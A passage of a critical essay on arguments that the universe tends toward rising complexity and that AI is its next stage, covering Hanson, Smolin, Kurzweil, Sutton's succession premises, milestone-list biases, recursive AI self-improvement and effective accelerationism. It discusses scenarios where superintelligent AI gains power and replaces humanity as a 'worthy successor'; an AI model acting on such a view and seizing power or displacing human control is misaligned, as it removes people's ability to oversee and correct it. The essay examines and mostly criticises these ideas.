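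In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues published a model in which expansion by a few civilizations determines what all civilizations observe. If intelligent life requires n unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet by time t grows as t^n. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Many stars will last for trillions of years, so most civilizations should arise long after today, and humanity seems strangely early. Hanson and his colleagues propose that expanding civilizations will fill the universe within a few billion years, which sets a deadline because new ones cannot arise in places already occupied.

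The model has three parameters: the number of steps, how often expanding civilizations appear and how fast they spread. With values fitted to the Earth's history and the empty sky, such civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and humanity could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They are not visible yet because they spread almost as fast as their light travels. If one began expanding a billion light-years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, its light would reach the Earth only about 110 million years before the civilization did (ignoring the expansion of space).

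Most civilizations in this model could still turn inward. The model requires only that some do not, which is a much weaker assumption than Smart's. But the model takes its number of steps from the history of a single planet, and humanity is early only if planets around small, long-lived stars are suitable for intelligent life. Nobody has observed an expanding civilization either.

### Smart's reply

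Smart answers that the choices of civilizations are not independent. If transcension is developmental, he argues, a civilization that resists it is a developmental failure, and such failures are very rare late in the life of a developing system. In a 2021 essay for Centauri Dreams, he adds that organisms become more predictable with age, as a comparison of adults with children shows.

This would answer the calculation above, because a shared cause could make all 1,000 civilizations behave alike. But a constraint that almost always works would not prevent an expansion that only one civilization needs to start. Cancer is a similar failure in biology. Nearly all of the roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body obey the controls on their growth, yet about one person in five develops cancer, which begins when a single lineage of cells escapes those controls and keeps dividing.

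The analogy also has no counterpart to the genome. Embryos develop reliably because each inherits instructions that selection has refined over a very long time. Civilizations on different planets share only the laws of physics and the chemistry that follows from them. For Smart's reply to work, those laws must somehow contain a programme for how civilizations develop, and some process must have selected the laws for containing it. He therefore turns to a theory in which universes reproduce.

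### Universes that reproduce

The physicist Lee Smolin proposed cosmological natural selection in 1992. As he summarizes it in *Temporal naturalism* (2013), the collapse inside a black hole ends in a bounce that creates a new region of space and time, and the constants of physics change slightly at each bounce. Universes that make many black holes produce many new universes, so a typical universe should have constants near a local peak of black-hole production. If our universe is typical, almost any small change to its constants should reduce the number of black holes it makes.

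In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Smolin explains why this process would also favour the ingredients of life. Carbon and oxygen help giant gas clouds cool and form massive stars, some of which become black holes. However, carbon-based observers would find themselves in a universe with carbon whether or not universes reproduce, and Smolin accepts that he cannot claim the presence of carbon as a unique prediction.

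He did make a riskier prediction about neutron stars. The core left by a supernova becomes a black hole if it is too heavy to remain a neutron star, so a lower maximum mass for neutron stars should mean more black holes. That maximum may depend on the mass of the strange quark, which has little effect on how stars form. Selection should therefore have lowered the limit, and *The status of cosmological natural selection* puts it at about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun.

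Astronomers then found a neutron star of 1.97 solar masses. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin argued that this was still just inside the range his theory allowed, and a year later he gave the limit as two solar masses. Brown, Lee and Rho had also written, in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008), that a neutron star of about two solar masses or more would cast serious doubt on the theory or refute it. In 2021 astronomers measured one at 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses, and in 2022 a less direct method gave 2.35 ± 0.17 for another. The measurements rule out Smolin's original limit and probably his revised one.

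The failed test may not refute the theory, because the test was uncertain. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) argues that a lower limit would add few black holes, and that supernovae might not produce more of them. If so, the theory escapes refutation but loses its best chance of support. No observation shows that black holes create universes or that constants change when they do.

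Smolin's theory treats life as a by-product of the conditions for black holes. But in *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* (1994), the mathematician Louis Crane conjectured that successful industrial civilizations make black holes, so universes that produce such civilizations have more offspring. He called this the meduso-anthropic principle, after the medusa stage of the jellyfish life cycle, in which polyps and medusae produce each other.

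Crane later co-wrote *Are Black Hole Starships Possible* (2009), which studies small artificial black holes as engines. The paper says his principle would be false if artificial black holes were impossible or useless, but it calls its own feasibility calculation far too tenuous to count as proof.

The cosmologist Edward Harrison proposed a similar idea, in which intelligent beings create universes suited to life. In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal develops this into cosmological artificial selection, in which intelligence deliberately shapes the next universe. He also cites a 1987 paper by Edward Farhi and Alan Guth on an obstacle to making a universe in a laboratory. In classical general relativity, the new universe would have to begin from a singularity, which nobody knows how to make.

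Even if universes reproduce as Crane suggests, selection would not clearly favour turning inward. The Milky Way probably contains around 100 million black holes left by stars. A civilization that retreats into one black hole adds at most one more, while a civilization that spreads through the galaxy could build one at each of a million stars. Universes with expanding civilizations would therefore have more offspring. Vidal's version could avoid this result, since one well-designed universe might have more descendants than many accidental ones. But the designers would have to set the physical constants on the far side of a black hole, and no existing theory explains how they could.

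## Machine intelligence as the next stage of cosmic evolution

Smart expects civilizations to build intelligent machines before they turn inward. Several other writers see these machines as the next stage of cosmic evolution and expect them to take over from living things as the carriers of rising complexity.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to displace DNA. He borrowed the idea of a "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first replicators were clay crystals and that organic molecules later displaced them. Culture already carries much of what one generation passes to the next, and Moravec argued that machines able to repair and improve themselves could carry all of it.

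Moravec later estimated when computers would match the speed of the human brain. He calculated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the human retina. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, which he rounded up to 100,000, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. A single AI processor now exceeds it on simple, low-precision arithmetic. But the estimate covers only speed, and it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much work per gram as the retina.

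James Lovelock, the chemist who proposed that life helps to regulate the Earth's climate, gave a gentler version in *Novacene* (2019). He predicted electronic beings that design themselves and think roughly 10,000 times as fast as people. He thought they would protect plants and animals, because they too would need a cool planet and living things help to keep it cool. Protecting life would be only an instrumental goal for these machines, so they would stop if they found a better way to cool the Earth.

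### Kurzweil's epochs and the law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil ties machines most closely to cosmic history. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides that history into six epochs, which he described to Big Think as stages in the evolution of information:

1. Physics and chemistry
2. Biology and DNA
3. Brains
4. Technology
5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence
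6. The universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads through it

Kurzweil attributes the sequence to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the subject of his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In his short statement for *What's Your Law?* (2004), he says that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which evolution uses to create the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially.

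Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. He expects people to merge with machines by 2045, multiplying their intelligence a billionfold, and calls this event the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, notes that he considers the Singularity inevitable. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates but stated his law of accelerating returns more narrowly: information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

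The narrower version is easier to defend because engineers do use computers to design better computers. The early epochs are not linked in this way. Stars made the carbon in DNA, but that process involved no design. Even in computing, better tools speed up progress only if the remaining problems don't get harder just as fast.

### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton offers an argument for succession that does not depend on any historical curve. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans inevitable for four reasons:

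1. Humanity has no government or consensus that decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He listed the same four points in a speech in Shanghai that September, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

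The first premise is true, but countries can stop something without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and a country that gave up superintelligence would have none, so the premise still gives the argument some support.

The second premise has no deadline, which makes it hard to refute. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades. He earlier put the chance of something like human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. The third premise is plausible if the second is true, since programs for chess and Go surpassed the best human players and kept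 improving.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, intelligence helps an agent gain power if it wants power and has no great disadvantage elsewhere. Human dominance over other animals fits the premise, but among people, power also depends on property, law, weapons and allies, and the cleverest people rarely rule. An AI that begins as a company's property would have to overcome all these obstacles unless people handed over control. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion with Sutton in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas raised a related doubt, saying that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones.

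Sutton's conclusion is also broad, because "augmented humans" could mean people who remain in charge and use better tools. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* asked him in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all."

Sutton brings in the history of the universe, which is absent from the four premises, when he turns to how people should feel about succession. He told Patel that the universe has four great stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed entities. He argued that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design and can therefore change it more freely.

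His own research plans make this contrast less clear. In the 2026 interview, he expected people to copy trained robots instead of teaching each one from scratch, which is a form of replication. He also said that nobody can specify the right concepts for an agent in advance, so it must learn them from its own world. Its designers would then understand how it learns but might not know what it has learned.

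Apart from his predictions, Sutton encourages people to take pride in AI, to regard it as their offspring if they choose, to keep change voluntary and to prefer decentralized cooperation to central control. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) combines prediction and recommendation in one sentence, writing that one can see AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and that, in that case, people should embrace it with courage and pride.

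Inevitability alone doesn't support that advice, since a forecaster who is certain that a hurricane will arrive still tells people to leave. Sutton called succession an "unalloyed good" in June 2025, but he told Patel that it could turn out well or badly.

### Milestones that converge on the present

Kurzweil needs evidence that history as a whole is accelerating, and the most striking evidence is a list of milestones that come closer and closer together. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, gives an especially neat one. He counts backward from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and halves the distance at each step. These are some of his entries, with the dates that his scale implies:

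| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing and the first high civilizations |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment and early steam engines |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the World Wide Web |

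Schmidhuber allows an error of about 10 per cent in each date. If the intervals between revolutions kept halving, infinitely many revolutions would occur before 2040. He calls this limit an Omega point, after Teilhard.

Kurzweil presents his version as a graph that combines 15 lists of major events, from the origin of the Milky Way to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

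A list with more recent events than old ones will produce such a line whether or not history accelerated. Suppose each event on the list is r times as old as the next one. If an event happened T years ago, the gap before the next event is

gap = T − T/r = T(1 − 1/r)

The gap is always the same fraction of T, so the graph is a straight line. With five events for every factor of ten in age, r is about 1.58 and each gap is about 37 per cent of T. A gap of 370 million years follows an event a billion years ago, and a gap of 370 years follows one a thousand years ago. Real lists are less regular, but this is hard to see on the graph. If the gaps varied between 10 and 90 per cent of T, the points would spread over less than one power of ten, on an axis that covers about ten powers of ten.

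The list can have this shape even if important events occur at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose λ of them happen each year, and a historian includes an event from t years ago with probability c/t, where c is a constant, because older events are less familiar. The expected number of listed events between T and 2T years ago is

∫ λ(c/t) dt = λc ln 2

which does not depend on T. The historian would list as many events from the past 100 to 200 years as from the past 100 million to 200 million. The resulting graph would show a dramatic acceleration that never happened.

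Schmidhuber warns that his own list may reflect a bias in how people and history books treat the past. They may devote equal space to exponentially longer periods as they go further back, so that recent events always seem to crowd together. He imagines a historian in 1525 who notes that printing reached Europe around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later and that the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals had kept halving, history would have ended in 1540. Schmidhuber also discloses that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the Omega point, which may lead him to notice patterns that suit him.

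Kurzweil's use of many lists does not remove the problem because, as Schmidhuber points out, the people who compiled them are all contemporaries and may share the same bias.

Part of the acceleration is surely real. Steam engines, electricity and computers all arrived within the last 1 per cent of the 40,000 years on Schmidhuber's list. But the graphs cannot separate real acceleration from the effect of remembering older events less well. They also leave out the early universe, where development slowed. The first nuclei formed within minutes, atoms after about 380,000 years and stars after 100 million years or more. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats this slowdown as a separate pattern from the later acceleration on Earth, so no single accelerating curve covers the whole history.

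### Modis and the bell curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis uses similar lists to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) used thirteen sets of milestones to argue that the growth of complexity had already reached its maximum rate and would slow down. In an update twenty years later, he noted that the exponential trend had predicted milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and said none had appeared.

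His latest analysis, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, which gives

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is the shared importance and ΔT is the time to the next milestone. He fits the results with a bell-shaped curve that peaks at milestone 13.7, between the internet at 13 and AI at 14. He expects another cluster of innovations around 2050 to add less complexity than AI.

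The formula calculates complexity from dates alone. In his list, fire comes 400,000 years before the next milestone and the internet comes 28 years before AI. The internet therefore adds about 14,000 times as much complexity as fire, although nobody has measured the complexity of either. AI's value must come from the fitted curve, because the next milestone has not happened yet.

The turning point also depends heavily on a few choices of milestone. The main evidence that growth is levelling off is the last three known gaps, which are 46, 46 and 28 years. If the list included the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning, the 28-year gap would split into gaps of 17 and 11 years, and the curve would keep rising steeply. Modis calls his method a heuristic and admits that choosing milestones is subjective, though he checked his choices against the views of prominent scientists.

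Both interpretations can fit the same data. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes Modis's earlier results as either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity. A logistic curve starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, forming an S shape. When it has reached a given fraction of that ceiling, it is below the original exponential by the same fraction. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, the two differ by only 5 per cent, which errors in the data can easily hide. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* makes the related point that small uncertainties in early data lead to very different forecasts.

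Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth always follows S-curves. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but replies that a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Computing has followed this pattern for decades, but that doesn't guarantee that a successor will always be ready.

### What measured series show

Kurzweil's best reply to the objection about memory is that computing has a measured record. A machine's speed and price do not depend on whether a historian considers it important. In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. For software, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed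 to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic test of text prediction. The time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

These records show that some kinds of progress are exponential and extremely fast, and faded memories of the distant past cannot explain this pattern. However, the records cover a short period and a narrow set of quantities. Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic computers appeared. That looks more like the result of a particular invention than a smooth continuation of a process that began with the first atoms. An article in *Communications of the ACM* adds that trends in chip speed cannot predict how many people will adopt the chips or what they will do with them.

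The records also do not establish Kurzweil's explanation that each advance made the next one easier. If it had, a steady number of researchers should have been enough to keep chips improving. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The curve stayed smooth partly because companies kept spending more to solve harder problems.

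### AI that helps to build AI

AI could change this if machines supplied the extra research effort. There are signs that this has begun. Cunningham and colleagues report that surveys and benchmark tests suggest AI is becoming more useful for finding better algorithms. But they count the share of technical advances that AI produces among the biggest unknowns, and they want AI companies to publish it. Even an accurate figure would not show how much AI speeds up research.

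Cunningham and colleagues also work out when this feedback would sustain an acceleration by itself. In their model, algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The model measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The total strength of the feedback is

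E = a + bc

where a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the rate of further improvement, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. If human labour and computing power stay fixed, growth accelerates when E is above 1, stays exponential when E is exactly 1 and slows when E is below 1.

For example, if a is 0.4, b is 0.6 and c is 0.5, then E is 0.7 and progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If AI becomes more useful in research and b rises to 1.4, E becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates even if they add neither.

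Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to sustain an acceleration. Since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software), the figure has been about 9 per cent. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but the figure seems to be rising, and they do not rule one out in the near future.

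Full automation would not guarantee an acceleration either. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but the model shows obstacles he left out. The difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines improve, or research could stall for lack of training data, computing power for experiments or some other input. AI might also get much better at improving AI without improving as quickly at other work.

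Even if an acceleration began, it would not show that the universe has a direction. E measures how strongly improvements in efficiency lead to further improvements, and the condition that E exceed 1 does not require complexity to increase. A better algorithm may be simpler than the one it replaces. Kurzweil could answer that the direction lies in the sequence of methods, from natural selection to brains to technology, each more powerful than the last. But that sequence is itself a short list of milestones that people chose after the fact, on the only planet they know well.

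Automated research would be a new and possibly very fast means of change, and its results would depend on what it was used for. Selective breeding was also much faster than natural selection, and breeders used it to produce maize with bigger ears, seedless grapes and dogs with shorter legs.

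## Effective accelerationism and the duty to continue the trend

Sutton advises people to welcome machine succession, while supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, urge people to speed it up. They hold that the growth of technology, markets and artificial intelligence continues a physical process much older than humanity, and that people should help it along.

The best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, a chip design company. He announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. In a discussion transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled meeting another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, in online audio chats, where they bonded over their dislike of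 AI safety and effective altruism. The name e/acc is a reply to that of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them consider advanced AI a grave danger.

### The argument in five premises

Verdon and bayeslord set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). It comes down to five premises:

1. **Physics:** matter that takes in energy from outside tends toward forms that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.
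2. **An interpretation of biology:** life, evolution and intelligence are products of this tendency, because they help matter to find and use energy.
3. **Social theory:** capitalism is also a form of intelligence. It moves resources to the companies and other groups that are most useful to civilization, and does so better than any central authority could.
4. **Forecast:** smarter civilizations that capture more energy will prevail over those that hold back.
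5. **Value:** this growth is good, and people ought to follow the "will of the universe".

Verdon and bayeslord conclude that people should speed up technology, protect free markets and resist central control. They have no special loyalty to biological life, because most free energy lies beyond the Earth and they expect intelligence to need non-biological bodies to reach it.

The *Notes* overstate even the physics. They cite Jeremy England's work to support the statement that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, but his result holds only under narrow conditions and concerns the energy absorbed on the way to a state. The claim about biology is sound if it means only that organisms need free energy, but it does not follow that selection always favors organisms that use more.

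The case for markets is stronger. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that prices let people act on it anyway. Verdon and bayeslord similarly argue that regulators have to rely on crude models of a chaotic system. But prices leave out harm to people outside the transaction, such as those who live downwind of a factory.

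They also rely on the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the members of an asexual population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three. Fitness then has an average of 2 and a variance of 1. In the next generation, three-quarters of the population belong to the more fertile type, so average fitness rises by 0.5 to 2.5. This increase equals the variance divided by the original average. If every member had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at 2.

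The theorem is about populations, in which successful types replace unsuccessful ones. Imagine 1,000 companies that each take the same gamble ten times, with a 90 per cent chance of growing by half and a 10 per cent chance of ruin. About 350 survive, each about 58 times its original size, so the companies' combined size has grown about twentyfold. A single civilization that takes the same gambles has the same average result, but a 65 per cent chance of losing everything.

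The physicist Steve Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon in a 2026 interview, suggesting that worried people would accept plenty of variance if they could reduce the chance of disaster. Verdon answered that removing extreme outcomes also removes breakthroughs. A rule that suppressed all variation would have that effect, but biologists can try thousands of vaccine designs while keeping dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories.

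### Verdon's later statements

Verdon still uses cosmic language. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he wrote, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." In October 2025, Extropic published a chip design and estimated that the chip could match graphics processors on a simple image test with about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

In the 2026 interview with Hsu, he described e/acc as a framework built from physics for saying what is good and moral. He measured progress by the free energy a civilization captures, using the Kardashev scale. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version of that scale, a civilization that uses P watts has the rating

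K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Chaisson puts world society's power use at 18 terawatts, which gives a K of about 0.73. Each tenfold increase in power use adds 0.1. Verdon advised a young person to find the work that would raise K the most.

He also said that he wanted to maximize how long civilization lasts, and called greater intelligence the "ultimate good". These are three different aims, and physics cannot be used to decide which should take priority when they conflict. A civilization that halved its power and did four times as much thinking per watt would have twice the intelligence but a lower Kardashev rating. High energy use also does not guarantee a long future, and cyanobacteria have lasted more than two billion years on a tiny fraction of the energy per organism that people use.

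Later in the same interview, he said he had once wanted no centralization at all but now thinks some balance is necessary. He can imagine a few simple rules for AI but wants none until people understand the technology better.

### From fact to value

Hume argued that facts alone cannot establish what ought to happen. Even if civilizations that are smarter and use more energy always prevail, nobody can conclude that they ought to prevail without also assuming that whatever prevails is good. The biologist T. H. Huxley, known for defending Darwin, attacked that assumption in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*.

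Huxley thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people because "fittest" sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He argued that evolution could explain how both kind and cruel impulses arose, but gave no reason to prefer the kind ones: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He concluded that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process. He later compared society to a walled garden, where the gardener keeps out the weeds that would otherwise take over.

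Gardeners are part of nature too, as Huxley conceded, but pointing this out weakens the case for e/acc further. If everything people do belongs to the cosmic process, so does a law that slows down AI, and the "will of the universe" is no reason to vote for or against it.

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains an argument against another way across the gap, defining "good" as whatever evolution or energy capture produces. Moore, whose targets included Spencer, noted that we can always ask whether what is produced is good. That question stays open even when we know what the words mean, unlike "is this bachelor unmarried?", so "good" cannot mean the same as "produced by evolution" or "produced by energy capture".

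Moore's argument has a well-known limit. "Water" and "H₂O" also differ in meaning, yet chemists discovered that they refer to the same substance. Verdon could likewise say that goodness has turned out to be energy capture or persistence, but the only evidence available to him would be how well the theory fits cases people are confident about.

Verdon told Hsu that pain is a rough signal of danger to one's persistence, so it makes more sense to measure persistence directly. But patients want an anaesthetic even when they would survive the operation without one. He also said that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. Goodness isn't one either, so if moral theories could rely only on such quantities, his own would be ruled out along with its rivals.

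A reader's comment under the *Notes* describes a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients return to the soil. The comparison is a little unfair, since a living person captures more free energy than a corpse. A follower of Verdon could recommend treatment for that reason, though it would be a strange reason to treat her.

Verdon compares people who call his view inhuman to those who rejected Galileo for saying that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. But Galileo's claim was about where the Earth is, and people could accept it without caring any less about what happened there.

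### If the trend cannot be stopped

A duty to continue the trend is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the trend is inevitable, since an inevitable trend would continue without anyone's help. The German jurist Rudolf Stammler raised this problem for Marxists in the 1890s, remarking that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon.

Both sides of the dilemma apply to Verdon. He told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that nobody can stop it. But in the same conversation he warned that a world government could stifle progress until an asteroid wiped everyone out, and he credited his movement with helping to prevent heavy regulation. He also believes in "hyperstition", the idea that believing something helps make it true. He says that people who dwell on AI catastrophe make one more likely, which would mean that the future depends partly on what people decide to believe.

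The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied to Stammler that human effort plays no part in an eclipse but is one of the causes of social change, so a result can be certain and still come about through people's efforts. This makes the forecast consistent, but it gives no particular person a reason to join in, because on his account enough people will do so anyway.

Some of the inevitability that AI developers feel comes from competition rather than thermodynamics. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says that some developers want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. A company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival, a coordination problem that an agreement can sometimes solve.

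Speed matters very little on a cosmic scale, so an accelerationist gains little by retreating to the more modest claim that the destination is fixed but people can still affect how soon they reach it. Bostrom showed how little speed matters in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers how much value a civilization loses by delaying its spread through space. If the available resources last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses about one part in 100 million of their value. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of permanent failure by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

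This calculation assumes that delay adds no risks of its own, such as war or permanent stagnation, and Verdon thinks it would. But anyone who reasons from the cosmic future has to compare the risks before considering the dates. The better reason to hurry is the humane concern that people who are ill today could die before a cure arrives, and that concern doesn't depend on a universal trend.

Greater speed may not require fewer restraints. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues on accelerationist grounds for pacing the most advanced AI, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." A serious accident could set a technology back by decades, as reactor accidents did for nuclear power in several countries.

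The advice might instead be about who takes part in the trend. Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" means that people who refuse new technology will die out, while those who build it will pass on their genes and ideas. Competition often works this way. A country that gave up computers, for example, would lose influence. But this is advice about self-interest, and it assumes that the builders keep the benefits. If machines displaced everyone, their builders would die out too.

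Once it matters who takes part, it also matters which technologies they build. Verdon debated this with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin calls his position d/acc. The show notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe it as more careful acceleration, meant to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. This position makes sense only if the direction of technology is not already fixed.

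### Complexity valued for itself

A stronger position is that complexity, or the growth of mind and pattern, is good in itself and would be just as good if the universe were becoming less complex. Hume's objection does not apply to this view, because its value premise is explicit. The dilemma of inevitability does not arise either.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defends a version of this view in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), named after the Russian movement to which Tsiolkovsky belonged. His basic values are joy, growth and choice, where growth means the emergence of new patterns. In 1997, Mark Lupisella and John Logsdon considered whether humans should settle Mars if microbes already live there. They asked whether people need a "cosmocentric ethic", one that gives priority to the universe and bases value on some feature of it.

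Dan Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, applies the idea to machines. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025.

Moore's own work gives some support to valuing complexity. He imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see, one exceedingly beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Many people would prefer an unseen universe of galaxies and crystals to one of uniform gas. But they would have to say which kind of complexity they meant, because the gas scores higher on the algorithmic measure. Moore also concluded that beauty nobody experiences has negligible value compared with the experience of beauty.

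Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) tests the view with a case in which complexity grows but conscious experience disappears. People copy their minds into computers and compete for work. Some win contracts by replacing parts of their minds with standard modules that are better at arithmetic or planning. Eventually the most efficient arrangement is a network of modules that trade with one another. This economy is richer and more complex than today's, but it may contain no conscious beings to enjoy it.

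In a second case, the workers stay conscious but give up play, humour and art. Bostrom suggests that these evolved partly to show off one's qualities, which workers don't need to do if an employer can inspect those qualities directly. He claims only that these outcomes are possible.

Hardly anyone would call the empty economy a triumph, although it would be one if complexity were all that mattered. Apparently Verdon would not call it one either. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. The *Notes* avoid the problem by predicting that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and layered enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones.

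Nobody knows whether that is true. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects that they say they cannot see, so some skilled behaviour does not need awareness. They are less accurate than people with normal sight, which weakly supports the *Notes*, but a machine need not share the brain's limits.

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single highest authority such as a democratic world government, which could use taxes or laws to protect forms of life that competition would eliminate. This is close to the outcome Verdon fears most. Both dangers are real, since unrestrained competition can destroy things people value, and so could a world government.

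Some complex things are bad. The parasite that causes the deadliest form of malaria has more than 5,000 genes and an elaborate life cycle in two hosts, and malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Someone who values complexity could answer that people and their societies are far more complex than the parasite, so eradicating it protects complexity overall. But a mind in agony is roughly as complex as the same mind at ease, so anyone who values only complexity has no reason to relieve the pain.

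This objection does not apply to Goertzel and Faggella because neither values only complexity. Goertzel also values joy, and Faggella requires a successor to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. But if other things matter too, a rise in complexity does not by itself show that the world has improved.

A successor's worth also would not settle whether it may replace people, just as a family does not gain a right to a house because it would make better use of it. Hsu presented Verdon with the view of someone for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon replied that evolution gave people the wish to see their own kind continue. But evolution also gave them curiosity and ambition, so this origin is no more a reason to dismiss loyalty to humanity than to dismiss enthusiasm for growth.

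Faggella's standard is also hard to apply, because there is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious. His practical conclusion is nearly the opposite of Verdon's. He wants governments to coordinate so that companies do not race to build a successor before anyone knows whether it would be worthy.

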